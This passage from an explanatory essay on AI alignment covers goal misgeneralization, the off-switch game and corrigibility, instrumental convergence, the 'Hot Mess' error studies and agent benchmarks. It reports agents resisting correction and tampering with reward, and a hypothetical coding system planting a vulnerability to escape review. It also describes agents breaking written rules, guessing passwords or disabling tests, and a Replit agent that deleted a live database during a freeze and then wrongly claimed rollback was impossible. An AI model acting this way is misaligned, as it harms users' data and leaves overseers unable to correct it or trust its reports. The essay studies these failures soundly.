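The test is less clear for an AI system that recommended glue to keep cheese on a pizza because it took a joke for serious advice. Shah and colleagues call this a mistake. However, while the system in the funeral example lacked information about the user's surroundings, this one had the text of the joke and failed to recognize it as a joke. If a probe could have found signs of sarcasm in the model's internal activity, the reason for the failure would arguably be intrinsic, and the same bad recipe would count as misalignment.

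Developers can use the test to decide where to look. They can in principle find an intrinsic reason by examining the system, whereas examining the uninformed agent would not reveal a maintenance record it has never seen. But they can't use the test to predict whether an agent will accept correction, because it classes both the compliant and the resistant agent as misaligned, although an order stops only the compliant one.

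### How an agent can learn the wrong goal

The power grid's developers chose a bad reward, but an agent can learn a mistaken objective even when the reward is good. *Goal misgeneralization* occurs when a trained system keeps its skills in a new situation but uses them for a goal its designers did not intend. In a *capability failure*, the system's skills fail in the new situation.

Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2022), in *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, gave the first experimental demonstrations. In one, they trained an agent to play CoinRun, a video game in which it starts at the left of a level and has to get past enemies and obstacles to reach a coin. The only reward was 10 for reaching the coin. They trained the agent for 200 million time steps on 100,000 levels, all with the coin at the right-hand end.

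The researchers then put the coin in random places. The agent still avoided the obstacles, but it generally ran past the coin to the end of the level. The reward had been correct throughout, but during training "get the coin" and "go right" had led to the same behaviour, and going right was apparently easier to learn. When the researchers placed the coin randomly in just 2% of the training levels, the agent learned to pursue it much more reliably.

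The agent might have learned to head for the wall beside the coin rather than to go right. To test this, Langosco and colleagues made the wall permeable. The agent reached the wall 114 times, and each time it went through and continued right. Yet the part of the system that estimated how promising each position was gave its highest ratings to positions just before the wall. Two parts of one system had thus learned different wrong goals, so it can be misleading to speak of *the* goal an agent has learned, even in a simple game.

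One agent can also fail in both ways. *Goal Misgeneralization* (Shah, Varma and colleagues, 2022) describes an agent that had to visit coloured spheres in the right order and learned in training to follow an expert guide. When the researchers turned its view upside down, it got stuck, which is a capability failure and would usually earn a score of about 0 or 1. When they replaced the expert with a guide that always took a wrong order, the agent skilfully followed it past the obstacles and collected repeated penalties, scoring much worse than it did when it got stuck.

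These demonstrations might be weak evidence about AI systems in use. Hadshar (2023), in *A Review of the Evidence for Existential Risk from AI via Misaligned Power-Seeking*, found no case of real-world harm from goal misgeneralization. Some of the demonstrations relied on crude differences between training and testing. Researchers also mostly observe a system's behavior, not its goals, if it has any, so a supposed goal may be just a habit that carried over badly to new conditions.

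Hadshar adds that the two kinds of failure are often hard to tell apart in practice. For example, a program learned to classify tumours as malignant when the photograph contained a ruler. One can say it competently pursued the wrong goal of finding rulers, or that it was bad at finding cancer. If wrong goals usually ruin performance in this way, developers are unlikely to deploy systems that have them.

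Langosco and colleagues quantified the distinction in a very simple grid world. They constructed paths through the grid and calculated the probability that each came from an agent heading for some square rather than a device following a fixed rule. The probability was 99.99% for paths that led efficiently to the wrong square and about 7% for paths that wandered at random. They acknowledge that the calculation quickly becomes impractical in large, complex environments.

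People who want to contain an error don't have to settle this. The tumour program gives its answer and stops, so another doctor can catch the error. The CoinRun agent gets around obstacles on its way to the end of the level, even if "going right" is only a habit. Hadshar herself says that a capable system that behaves as if it had the wrong goal may be misaligned for all practical purposes. Her reassurance about deployment also depends on testing, and the CoinRun agent would have passed any test in which the coin was at the right end of the level.

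Some evidence has since come from more advanced systems. Shah and colleagues' 2025 report describes an experiment by Denison and colleagues (2024) in which AI systems could game their objectives in minor ways during training, such as by telling users what they wanted to hear. The systems occasionally went on to tamper with their own code to change their reward. But Shah and colleagues had not yet seen goal misgeneralization produce goals that extend far into the future, and they consider this the most uncertain step on the path to an AI system that deliberately deceives people.

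### The off-switch game

Researchers call a system *corrigible* if it "cooperates with what its creators regard as a corrective intervention", a definition that *AI Research Considerations for Human Existential Safety (ARCHES)* (2020) quotes from Soares and colleagues. One proposal for making agents corrigible is to leave them unsure about what people want.

*The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) models this as a game between a robot and a person. The robot can act at once, bypassing the off switch; switch itself off, which is worth 0; or announce its plan and let the person decide whether to switch it off. The robot wants whatever is best for the person but doesn't know how much the action is worth to them.

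Suppose the robot believes that an action is worth +10 with a probability of 0.6 and −20 with a probability of 0.4. Acting at once has an expected value of

0.6 × 10 − 0.4 × 20 = −2

If the robot defers to a person who knows the true value, the person allows the action when it is good and stops it when it is bad. The expected value is then 0.6 × 10 = 6. The robot defers because the person's decision gives it useful information, not because anyone programmed it to obey.

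This reason weakens as the robot becomes more confident. The last column of the table adds a simple kind of human error, in which the person decides wrongly 5% of the time, whatever is at stake.

| Robot's probability that the action is good | Act at once | Defer to a person who is always right | Defer to a person who is wrong 5% of the time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | −2 | 6 | 5.3 |
| 90% | 7 | 9 | 8.45 |
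| 99% | 9.7 | 9.9 | 9.4 |
| 100% | 10 | 10 | 9.5 |

When the robot is 99% confident, it gains only 0.2 by deferring, even if the person never errs. If it would lose more than that by waiting for an answer, it does better to act without asking. The gain also disappears if the person errs more than about 2% of the time. At 60% confidence, the robot would still defer to someone who was wrong 40% of the time.

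Hadfield-Menell and colleagues prove more generally that if the person is perfectly rational, the robot never has a reason to disable the switch, and it has a positive reason to leave the switch alone if it thinks the action could be either good or bad. If the person makes mistakes, the result depends on how the robot's uncertainty compares with the person's unreliability. *The AI off-switch problem as a signalling game* (2025) reaches a similar conclusion in a model where the person first communicates their preferences. In that model, when the person isn't fully rational, the robot leaves the switch alone only if it is uncertain.

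Sometimes a robot should not defer. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues give the example of a self-driving car that shouldn't offer an off switch to the toddler it is taking to preschool. They also show that designers can't just make a robot as uncertain as possible, because it would then be poor at choosing useful actions, and more so when it has more actions to choose from. Another limitation is that the person is the robot's only source of information in the game. If it had other sources, a robot might disable the switch, find out more and then decide for itself.

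In the game, doubts about facts and doubts about values have the same effect. The uninformed agent would have a reason to consult the operators if it suspected they knew something about the line, even if it was sure it shared their objective. But the probabilities in the game are the robot's own, and they may be wrong. Suppose the robot is 99% sure that an action is good, when actions of that kind are good only 60% of the time. It expects to gain 9.7 by acting at once, but people lose 2 on average. Overconfidence therefore makes the robot less inclined to ask first, even when people most need it to.

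### A sign error that disables the switch

Carey (2017), in *Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework*, objected that a robot of this kind accepts correction only if its designers have described people's values to it accurately enough. A programming error can violate that condition.

In Carey's example, a machine chooses between a safe action worth 1 and a risky action equally likely to be worth 2 or −50. A person knows the risky action's value and gives the machine orders. There is a 10% chance that the machine's programmers have reversed a sign, in which case it values the risky action at 2 or 54 instead of 2 or −50. The faulty machine then always prefers the risky action, whatever the person orders and whatever it learns from the order. In 5% of games, a faulty machine takes the risky action when it is worth −50, which lowers the average result by 2.5. No game can gain more than 2, so the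 average result is negative.

Giving the person an off switch doesn't help, because the faulty machine expects to gain by ignoring it. Carey considers several repairs:

- **Hard-coded obedience.** The machine must shut down when told to. The person can then order the safe action and shut the machine down if it starts on the risky one, for an average result of 0.9. But if the machine finds a route that avoids the point at which the switch works, the result is negative again.
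- **A large reward for shutting down.** The faulty machine now shuts down, but so does the sound one, and nobody gets any benefit from either.
- **A reward that makes up for being shut down.** The machine gets whatever it expected to earn by continuing. This works if avoiding the switch costs the machine a little, but fails if avoiding it brings a small benefit, such as being able to use the switch's parts for something else.

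As with Flint's robot, a reversed sign gives the machine a mistaken objective, and here it also removes the machine's reason to accept correction.

Carey points out that an off switch is for when everything else has gone wrong, so it shouldn't depend on the rest of the system being correct. He prefers systems that obey a shutdown command as long as one small, verified part of them works. His examples of machines that avoid the switch suggest that this part must also prevent them from doing so.

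The machine's model of people's values can also be incomplete rather than reversed. In *Should Robots be Obedient?*, Milli, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues (2017) simulated robots that infer what a person wants from the person's orders. When a robot's model left out features the person cared about, the robot obeyed less than it should have and could do worse than a robot that followed every order. When the model included irrelevant features, the robot obeyed more than it would have with a correct model but still did better than the robot that followed every order.

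An omission from an agent's model of its operators could make the agent less obedient. Suppose an agent running a power grid has a model that includes prices and power cuts but not wear on the lines. An order to reduce the load on a line that seems to have spare capacity then makes no sense to the agent, so it may conclude that the operator has made an error.

Milli and colleagues recommend giving robots too many features rather than too few. They also tested a robot that obeyed its first ten orders while checking how often its own model would have led it to obey. If that was too rare, the robot inferred that its model was missing something and kept following orders. Carey replies that an agent protected against only some kinds of error is still incorrigible when it has the others. Milli and colleagues don't recommend blind obedience in the long run, because people give bad orders and a robot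 with a good model can do better by sometimes disobeying.

*Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents* (2025) presents a more general negative result for agents that simply maximize expected reward. In its model, shutting down gives no reward, some catastrophic states wrongly give a positive reward, and the agent can tamper with its reward. Like the off-switch game, this result applies to ideal maximizers. Real agents are closer to what Grace calls pseudo-agents, and they might obey an order to stop out of trained habit, without calculating whether stopping would increase their reward. The models therefore show that being good at pursuing an objective doesn't guarantee obedience, but they can't show how often real agents will disobey.

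### Understanding people and sharing their aims

The psychologist Steven Pinker has objected that a system capable enough to be dangerous wouldn't make such crude mistakes. He argues that intelligence includes working out what someone means by an incomplete instruction and balancing one aim against another. On this view, an agent that wrecks a transmission line to meet a monthly target isn't intelligent enough to threaten anyone.

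In *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, Thorstad (2026) makes a similar argument about language models. He disputes a scenario by the computer scientist Stuart Russell in which people ask a superintelligent system to cure cancer as quickly as possible, and it gives everyone tumours so that it can test treatments. Thorstad gave GPT-4o the same goal and asked whether it would do this. The model refused and gave sensible moral reasons. Thorstad also argues that goals should misgeneralize less as systems become more capable and train on a wider range of situations. Results from CoinRun partly support this claim, since a little variety in training helped a great deal.

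The usual reply is that an agent can understand an intention without sharing it. Langosco and colleagues compare trained agents with humans, whom evolution selected for passing on their genes but who care more about things like food and love. People who understand this don't usually decide to have as many children as possible. The agent that followed the wrong guide is a cruder example. It could observe its penalties, so it had the information it needed to correct its course, but its training hadn't taught it to do so.

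A system's understanding of people can even make a mistaken objective more harmful. In one of DeepMind's hypothetical scenarios, developers reward a coding system according to how many of its changes go into use. It learns to pursue that number instead of good code. Because it understands what its reviewers look for, it can take shortcuts where they are unlikely to notice. When they later trust it with more permissions, it inserts a vulnerability that lets it deploy code without oversight. A system that understood its reviewers less well would have been easier to catch.

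Pinker's objection is therefore strong against stories in which an AI system misreads a request, and it gives some reason to expect fewer such errors from better systems. It is much weaker against the compliant and resistant agents, because those agents know what the operators want. It may still have some force for language models, because they learn about human aims from the same text that shapes their behaviour, and developers then train them to act on those aims. GPT-4o's answer is only limited evidence of this. Hadshar warns that a language model that expresses a desire for power may merely be imitating its training data, and the same caution applies to a model that says it would refuse.

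### From avoiding a switch to seeking power

Resistance to correction is an example of *instrumental convergence*, the idea that agents with very different final goals may have reason to pursue some of the same intermediate ones, such as staying switched on and acquiring resources. As Russell puts it, in a line Hadfield-Menell and colleagues repeat, "you can't fetch the coffee if you're dead". Carlsmith relies on this idea to argue that agents would by default have reason to seek power.

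Thorstad argues that people often run together three claims of very different strength:

1. *Goal realization:* Some things, such as power, would help agents achieve a wide range of goals.
2. *Goal pursuit:* A wide range of agents would probably pursue those things.
3. *Catastrophic goal pursuit:* They would pursue them so far that, if they succeeded, humanity would permanently lose control of its future in an existential catastrophe.

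The second claim doesn't follow from the first, because agents usually care about more than one thing. Money would help Thorstad achieve many of his goals, but he wouldn't rob a bank even if he could get away with it, because he also values fairness and other people's welfare. The third claim is even stronger. An AI system that valued green tea slightly too much would be misaligned, but nobody would expect it to overthrow humanity for that reason. To support the third claim, one has to argue that AI systems will care far too little about whether they disempower people, or will care so much about something else that it outweighs this concern.

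Turner and colleagues (2021) tried to support instrumental convergence mathematically by studying agents that choose between states of a simple world. In Thorstad's illustration, an agent can shut down, which leaves it in one state forever, or enter one of two rooms, each of which offers several further states. If any assignment of rewards to the states is shuffled in every possible way, at least as many of the shuffled versions favour entering a room as favour shutting down, because the rooms offer more states that could receive a high reward. In this sense, keeping options open is best for "most" goals.

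Thorstad raises two main objections to using this result as a prediction:

- **Dreamland.** Suppose that shutting down led to a large network of harmless states, in which the agent did nothing but count sheep. By the same reasoning, most agents should prefer to go there and stay. If they would, engineers have an easy way to make agents harmless. If they wouldn't, because all the sheep-counting states are much alike, then counting states is a poor guide to behaviour.
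- **Shuffled values.** An agent acts on the values it has and not on shuffled versions of them. Someone who values helping an old lady across the street at 1 and robbing her at −100 didn't narrowly escape having those values the other way round. In the same way, an AI system with reasonably good training isn't just lucky if it prefers shutting down to harming people.

The second objection is convincing against the theorem alone, since developers don't choose goals at random. How reassuring it is depends on how close training comes to the intended goal. CoinRun shows that training can miss that goal even when the reward is correct, though Thorstad can fairly answer that nobody has seen such an error on anything like the scale the third claim requires. Hadshar judged in 2023 that the theoretical case for power-seeking was relatively strong and the empirical evidence weak. If Thorstad is right,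 the theoretical case also needs more specific assumptions about how developers build and train AI systems.

Like Grace's argument about weak pseudo-agents, his critique is more reassuring about an AI takeover than about smaller failures. The cases of the resistant agent and Carey's faulty machine depend only on a modest version of the second claim, that an agent will sometimes pursue what its current task requires even when somebody tries to stop it.

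Thorstad's bank example also suggests a way to prevent this. He would like more money, but his other values keep him from robbing a bank. Similarly, a grid agent that aimed to deliver more power would still reduce the load when told to if it gave enough weight to its operators' instructions.

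## What experiments show about the errors of AI agents

Arguments about what an agent would have reason to do can't show how real agents go wrong. Suppose an agent deletes a database it should have kept. The deletion may be a blunder that the agent probably wouldn't repeat on another try, or it may follow from the way the agent pursues its task and so happen nearly every time. Only the blunder comes close to the random error that the locality argument requires.

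In *The Hot Mess of AI*, Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026) proposed measuring the difference by giving a model the same task many times and checking whether it keeps going wrong in the same way. They did this work in a fellowship programme of the AI company Anthropic.

### Splitting an error into bias and variance

Suppose somebody asks a model 30 times how many of a company's folders hold customer records, and the right answer is 10. The *bias* is the distance between the model's average answer and the right one. The *variance* is the average squared distance between the individual answers and the model's own average. Together they make up the average squared error:

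error = bias² + variance

*Error-incoherence* is the variance divided by the error, or the share of the error that comes from inconsistency between attempts.

| The 30 answers | Bias² | Variance | Error | Error-incoherence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 14 every time | 16 | 0 | 16 | 0% |
| 6 half the time, 14 half the time | 0 | 16 | 16 | 100% |
| 10 half the time, 14 half the time | 4 | 4 | 8 | 50% |

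If the correct answer is 10, a model that always answers 14 has the same mean squared error as one that answers 6 and 14 equally often, but averaging repeated answers reduces only the second model's error. For a model that answers 10 and 14 equally often, averaging four independent answers cuts the variance from 4 to 1 and the error from 8 to 5. More averaging can't bring the error below 4, because the squared bias stays at 4.

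Hägele and colleagues use related formulas for multiple-choice questions, where a model assigns a probability to each option, and for coding tasks, where the code passes or fails each test. They compare failures dominated by bias to the steady pursuit of a wrong goal, and failures dominated by variance to industrial accidents.

Jascha Sohl-Dickstein, who co-wrote the "hot mess" paper, suggested in 2023 that more intelligent entities behave less coherently. In a small survey, four people listed 60 entities, which included animals and other organisms, well-known humans, institutions and AI models. Five others ranked them by intelligence, and six more by coherence, meaning how well a single set of goals explains an entity's behaviour. Within each category, the entities ranked higher for intelligence tended to rank lower for coherence. Eleven people's impressions are weak evidence. Also, someone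 with many unrelated goals could rank low for coherence while being good at achieving all of them.

### The Hot Mess experiments

The main experiments used models from 2025 or earlier: Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4, OpenAI's o3-mini and o4-mini, and several sizes of Qwen3, a family of openly available models. The tasks were two sets of multiple-choice questions (one on difficult science, one on general knowledge), 500 software repairs from real projects, and questions about safety, such as how the model would respond to being disconnected. Hägele and colleagues collected at least 30 attempts at each question. For the multiple-choice sets, they used ten different selections of worked examples in the prompt and collected three attempts with each, so some of the variance comes from changes in the prompt.

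Their most robust finding is that errors became less consistent as models reasoned for longer or took more actions. Harder questions take longer, so difficulty could explain part of this. To check, they split the attempts at each question by whether the amount of reasoning was above or below the median. Accuracy was about the same in both groups, but error-incoherence was substantially higher in the longer attempts. The same was true of repairs that took more actions.

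The results for model size were mixed. Larger Qwen3 models made fewer errors. Their remaining errors were more consistent than those of smaller models on easy questions and less consistent on the hardest ones, though the trend on the hardest questions was noisy. Hägele and colleagues also trained their own small models, with 47,000 to 5 million parameters, to imitate a program that moves step by step towards the lowest point of a bowl-shaped function. As these models grew, their bias fell faster than their variance, meaning that they learned where the lowest point was sooner than they learned to reach it reliably.

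Hägele and colleagues collected 320 answers from o4-mini to each science question and averaged them in groups of up to 32. As the formula predicts, the variance fell in inverse proportion to group size and the bias stayed the same. A larger reasoning allowance also made most models' errors slightly more consistent, but the effect was much smaller than the difference in consistency between naturally short and naturally long attempts.

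Averaging out an agent's errors requires several attempts before anything irreversible happens. Suppose the storage agent wrongly classifies a folder of customer records as clutter in 10% of attempts, independently each time. If it makes five attempts and follows the majority before deleting anything, it will be wrong about 0.9% of the time. If it runs on five nights and each night deletes whatever it classifies as clutter, the records have a 59% chance of surviving all five. The errors are equally inconsistent in both cases, but in the second case a single mistake deletes the records. Hägele and colleagues make the same point about agents in general, which usually can't undo their actions and try again. Inconsistency therefore limits the harm from errors only where people can compare attempts before acting or undo what an attempt did, for instance by restoring a backup.

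They also warn about bias from training, which they divide into the gap between a model's behaviour and the objective it was trained on, and the gap between that objective and what people wanted. They think the second gap was negligible in their own tasks, which had right answers and tests. Where developers specify the training objective badly, they worry that the second gap "would come to dominate the error", because greater capability would shrink the other sources of error. The power-grid agent rewarded for monthly output is an example, since a more capable version would overload the line more consistently.

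### What the measure leaves out

*Anthropic's "Hot Mess" paper overstates its case*, a post on the forum LessWrong, objects that the share of error due to variance does not measure the size of the error or the competence of the system. By that measure, a model with a variance of 0.001 and a bias of 0.000001 would be extremely "incoherent" even though it would almost always be right. A broken model that gives the same answer to every question would be perfectly coherent.

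The formula for coding tasks shows how far this can go. For a single test that an agent either passes or fails, error-incoherence turns out to equal the pass rate:

| Attempts out of 30 that pass | Error | Bias² | Variance | Error-incoherence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 27 | 0.10 | 0.01 | 0.09 | 90% |
| 15 | 0.50 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 50% |
| 3 | 0.90 | 0.81 | 0.09 | 10% |

An agent that passes a test 27 times out of 30 and one that passes 3 times have the same variance, but the more reliable agent looks nine times as incoherent because variance makes up a larger share of its error. On a single test, more failures lower that share, so it doesn't automatically rise with task length. The main result is therefore not obvious in the way some readers thought, since it doesn't follow just from longer tasks producing more mistakes.

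The post's second objection is that bias can come from inability. The smallest models in the bowl experiment missed the bottom because they couldn't calculate the steps well enough, not because they had a different goal. Bias fell as model size increased, which shows that larger models were more skilful but is very little evidence about whether a highly capable model would have the right goals.

Variance can be just as misleading. One commenter pointed out that the best strategy in some games is to choose at random, so a perfect rock-paper-scissors player would vary its moves from game to game. Variance also depends on which outcome researchers measure. If the storage agent reached the same records through a different account on each run, its route would vary even though the records were lost every time.

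One of the researchers replied that they agreed with some of the criticism, and suggested that "cross-sample error-consistency" would be a more precise name for what the team had measured. The researcher said that the team had not studied how few errors models make, or whether the errors within a single attempt tend to go together, and that some of their writing had overstated what the results imply for superintelligence. The revised paper's abstract uses "error-incoherence" instead of "incoherence". In their revised blog post, Hägele and colleagues call the results "a piece of evidence" about future failures instead of "evidence", and add that their method needs well-defined targets, which open-ended goals and hidden objectives lack.

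The researchers kept the broader conclusion that future failures may look more like industrial accidents than the pursuit of goals nobody trained for. They also kept the argument that systems which optimize a fixed goal are a vanishingly small fraction of all possible systems of their kind. The objection in the LessWrong post is that the same is true of systems that write grammatical English, yet developers have built those by training for them.

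Another commenter offered a reasonable defence of the paper. If capable systems usually learned the wrong goal and pursued it well, as the CoinRun agent did, their failures should be consistent. Inconsistent failures are therefore some evidence that systems don't usually fail this way, though the commenter called that evidence extremely weak. The post's author replied that a system concealing its aims could look inconsistent and friendly for as long as anyone was measuring it.

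A single number can also combine failures that have different causes. Suppose a folder contains a note with an instruction for the storage agent to keep all customer records. The agent might read the note but lose track of it thousands of steps later, never open the folder, or delete the records with the note still in view. Each failure could add to the variance by occurring in some runs and not others, but the three need different remedies. Researchers could separate them by repeating the note just before the deletion and by prompting the agent to look for instructions first. If the agent still deleted the records, the problem would be how much weight it gives the note. Losing track of the note is probably the most likely of the three to become more common in longer runs.

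### Whether early errors breed later ones

Errors can differ between attempts and still cluster within one attempt. In *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025) tested whether a model's early mistakes make later ones in the same run more likely.

In a simple case, every step succeeds with the same probability p and one mistake ruins the task. A model then has an even chance of finishing a task of about ln(0.5)/ln(p) steps. That is about 69 steps if p is 99% and 693 if p is 99.9%, so a small improvement per step makes much longer tasks possible.

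Sinha and colleagues gave language models a list of common words, each paired with a number from −99 to 99. In every turn, the model received a word and had to add its number to a running total. Most models were nearly perfect on the first turn. But when they had to answer without reasoning first, even the best openly available model in the main comparison, Qwen3-32B, had less than a 50% chance of keeping the total correct for 15 turns.

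One explanation is that models perform poorly on long inputs. To separate this from the effect of a model's own mistakes, the researchers wrote artificial histories in which a chosen share of the earlier answers was wrong. With no errors in the history, very large models were still almost perfect at turn 100. As the share of errors rose, their accuracy fell. The researchers call this *self-conditioning* and found it in larger models too. They suggest it happens because models learn in training to continue a text in the most likely way, and a text full of mistakes is likely to continue with more.

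Qwen3 models that reasoned before answering did not have this problem. Their accuracy at turn 100 stayed about the same even when every earlier answer was wrong. Reasoning also let models do far more in a single turn. GPT-5 could add up 2,176 numbers with at least 80% accuracy and Claude Sonnet 4 could add up 432, while large models that answered without reasoning first could add up no more than six. Taking a majority vote over several attempts helped only slightly.

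For models that reason, this experiment supports the idea that one mistake doesn't lead to more. The original mistake remains, though, so a total that is off by 40 stays off by 40 even if the model adds correctly from then on. Sinha and colleagues caution that adding numbers leaves out much of what can go wrong in real work, and they also found self-conditioning in more realistic tests of agents.

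Developers have good reasons to make agents more reliable, but doing so also lets mistaken plans run longer, because random slips can end them. If an agent with a mistaken plan slips on 1% of its steps, and any slip ends the plan, half of such plans will fail within 69 steps. At a slip rate of 0.1%, it takes about ten times as many steps for half to fail.

### How hard agents try

An agent that gives up easily does less damage with a bad goal. To find out how hard language models try, Everitt, Gârbacea and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the Goal-Directedness of Large Language Models*, compared what a model achieves with what its abilities would allow:

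goal-directedness = (actual result − random result) / (result with full use of its abilities − random result)

In one task, a model had to build the tallest possible tower from two blocks, using measurements that were off by about 10%. Suppose that choosing blocks at random gives an average height of 15 centimetres, and that the model could average 17 if it made full use of its measuring skill. If its towers average 16, its goal-directedness is 0.5, because it achieves half of the possible improvement over random choice. A clumsy model that does its best can therefore score 1, higher than a skilled model that doesn't.

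Everitt and colleagues tested eight models from Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic in spring 2025, running each task 30 times. Most fell short of full goal-directedness. They measured each block fewer times when measuring was only part of the task. Gemini 1.5 Pro, for instance, wrote that it should probably take several measurements but continued after taking one. Telling a model to "really go for it" helped a little. In another task, a tower of blocks kept falling, and the models that scored higher elsewhere were generally also more likely to rebuild it.

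This behavior looks more like that of Grace's weak pseudo-agents than that of an agent that maximizes a goal. But the models are now old, and the tests covered only the goals in the prompt. A model that took too few measurements may have been following a habit of finishing quickly, which would itself be a learned goal.

AI agents can also pursue a user's goal regardless of whether it is feasible, safe or sensible in context, a tendency that Shayegani, Hines and colleagues (2025) call *blind goal-directedness* in *Just Do It!?*. They wrote 90 tasks for agents that operate a desktop computer. In a third of them, harmless instructions become harmful in context, such as a request to post the contents of a file that turns out to contain a threat. Another third are ambiguous, and the rest are contradictory or impossible.

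Across nine models, the agents showed blind goal-directedness in 80.8% of tasks on average and fully carried out the undesired action in 41.3%. Claude Opus 4 had the lowest rate of blind goal-directedness, at 63.3%, and DeepSeek-R1 had the highest, at 95.5%. Two small models completed only about a fifth of the undesired actions, mostly because they weren't able to do more.

The impossible tasks most resemble the case of the storage agent's locked folder. One required agents to create, on a 54-gigabyte disk, a 20,000-gigabyte swap partition, which is an area of disk that serves as extra memory. After failing in the graphical interface, agents tried powerful terminal commands and sometimes damaged the virtual machine so badly that it would no longer start. Researchers can replace a virtual machine by loading a fresh copy, but the same damage to somebody's own computer would have been harder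 to undo.

The researchers refined the tasks until they reliably brought the behaviour out, so the 80.8% is not an estimate of how often agents behave like this in ordinary use. Another AI model labelled the runs. In a check of 48 runs, about 94% of its labels matched those given by people, though roughly one in eleven of its findings of blind goal-directedness was wrong. Many of the failures were also failures to notice something, which better models should make less often.

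Instructions helped, but not reliably. When the researchers told agents to pause and reflect before each step, Claude Opus 4's rate fell from 63.3% to 21.1%. Other models improved less, and some reasoned correctly and then ignored their conclusion. One agent noted that a command would expose private files and named a safer command, but still ran the first one.

### Newer agents and tasks they can't finish

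Newer models cause far fewer accidents in ordinary office work. *WorkBench Revisited* (2026) repeated a test of 690 tasks, such as sending emails and arranging meetings. In the original test, GPT-4 caused unintended harm, for example by emailing the wrong person, in 26% of tasks. Claude Fable 5 did so in 1.9% and completed 98% of the tasks. The two versions of the test differ somewhat, but not enough to explain the improvement. This improvement supports the DeepMind view that mistakes come largely from a lack of capability. A few of the remaining mistakes still did irreversible harm.

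However, *LiveClawBench* (2026), a test of AI assistants, found that safety did not rise steadily with performance. Unsafe behaviour often came from doing too much, such as gathering or changing more information than the task needed. One difference between the tests is that an agent can nearly always finish WorkBench's tasks properly, so WorkBench can't show what the agent does when it should stop.

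*OSWorld 2.0* (2026) found that on long computer tasks, GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7 tended to force their way past unexpected difficulties when they could have paused or asked for help. One agent repeatedly shut down an office program and ignored its warnings about recovering documents. Strong models can also flounder. In *OSWorld-Pro* (2026), Claude Opus 5 Max once spent 59 steps on actions unrelated to its goal, which looks much more like incoherence than an attempt to work around an obstacle.

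*Knowing When to Stop* (Chen, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) took 102 software repairs that agents could normally do and added obstacles, such as files the agent had no permission to change. The researchers recorded 19,371 runs with eight models and marked the step at which each agent had seen enough to know that it was stuck, usually after about seven or eight steps out of a maximum of 80. Where only outside help could solve the problem, agents reached that point in 98.6% of runs, but in 33.5% they continued until they ran out of steps.

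Most of this persistence was merely wasteful. In only about 4% of runs did the agent make an unsafe request after it had enough evidence to stop, such as guessing an administrator's password, reading protected credentials or disabling the tests the code was supposed to pass. The researchers detected no unsafe requests before that point. The agents had enough information about the obstacle, but many runs ended only when they reached the limit of 80 steps. A fixed limit is crude, but it stops a run whatever the reason for the error.

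In *Unfinished-Bench*, Lee, Hwang and colleagues (2026) built seven imaginary organizations with staff lists, documents and chat messages, and wrote 97 scenarios in which an agent could finish its task only by breaking a written rule. For example, a payment might need a second signature when the person who could sign was away. Twelve openly available models attempted the tasks with and without encouragement to persist, which consisted of instructions to see the task through and up to six automatic reminders if the agent stopped.

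| Where the agent found the rule | Rule broken, without encouragement | Rule broken, with encouragement |
|---|---|---|
| In the user's instructions | 4.7% | 8.5% |
| In an internal document | 32.2% | 43.6% |

Agents that broke a rule had rarely overlooked it. In 98.3% of the cases where agents broke a rule from a document after encouragement, the text had appeared on their screen before they first used a work tool. In a sample of these runs, 89% of the agents had written the rule down before acting. Losing track and never looking, two of the three failures that the Hot Mess measure might merge, therefore explain little here. The agents gave the rule too little weight, and they most often cited the user's goal as the reason.

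Lee and colleagues ran each combination only once, so their results can't be used to calculate error-incoherence. But if each attempt is scored as pass or fail, and keeping the rule counts as passing, the share of error that comes from inconsistency can't be larger than the share of attempts that keep the rule. With encouragement, OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b broke 89.7% of the rules in documents, so at most about 10% of its error could come from inconsistency. Running it again and taking a vote would mostly produce the same violation. GLM 5.3 broke only 1.0% of them, so almost all of its error could come from inconsistency. Whether an agent's failures look like accidents or like a policy can depend on the model and the situation, and an average over many models hides this.

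Agents could not finish the tasks in these scenarios without a violation, so we can infer little about everyday work from the rates. But developers routinely give similar encouragement to agents that work alone. *Don't Leave the Task Unfinished* (2026) found larger effects in a similar test. A set-up that encouraged persistence raised the violation rate from 38.9% to 68.8% across three open models, and from zero to 27.1% in a commercial one. Users who stayed quiet made little difference, but a user who asked questions during the work brought the rate back to its earlier level.

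Giving agents a way to hand the task back also helps. When Chen and colleagues gave their agents a tool for calling in a human, and told them when to use it, the share of runs that used up the whole budget fell from 34.0% to 6.7%. Unsafe requests made after the evidence had arrived fell from 3.89% to 0.68%. An agent that uses such a tool ends its error much as the backup program does, by stopping where somebody will notice. But one of the eight models, Qwen3-Coder-30B, rarely used the tool.

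## What deployed AI systems did when something blocked them

Researchers can block an agent on purpose and record every step it takes. When something blocks a deployed agent, people usually learn how it responded after it has done damage, and often from an incomplete account. We can still ask the same questions about each incident: what the system treated as its task, what blocked it, whether it tried another way, whether it stopped when told, how far the harm spread and what ended it.

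### Two deleted databases

In July 2025, the software entrepreneur Jason Lemkin was trying out Replit's coding agent on a project under a "code and action freeze", which was supposed to prevent any change to the live system. The agent deleted the live database anyway, along with data on more than 1,200 executives and over 1,190 companies (Fortune, 2025).

When Lemkin questioned the agent, it wrote that it had panicked because its queries returned nothing, and that it had run commands without the human approval its instructions required. If that is right, the empty results were the obstacle, and deleting the database did nothing to get around them. This looks more like the haphazard behaviour in *Agent Meltdowns* than an attempt to get around an obstacle. The agent didn't have to find a way past the freeze either, because in practice the freeze was an instruction that nothing technical enforced.

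The agent also told Lemkin that a rollback, which restores an earlier version of the data, would not work. He believed it at first, but later recovered the data himself. If he had never checked, the loss might have become permanent. Lemkin thought the agent had either made up its answer or not known what was possible. Its claim that it panicked may also be unreliable, because a model's explanation of its own behaviour is more generated text, not a record of what caused that behaviour.

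Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, said the company had begun to separate development databases from live ones automatically. Unlike the freeze, this separation should protect live data regardless of how an agent interprets its instructions.

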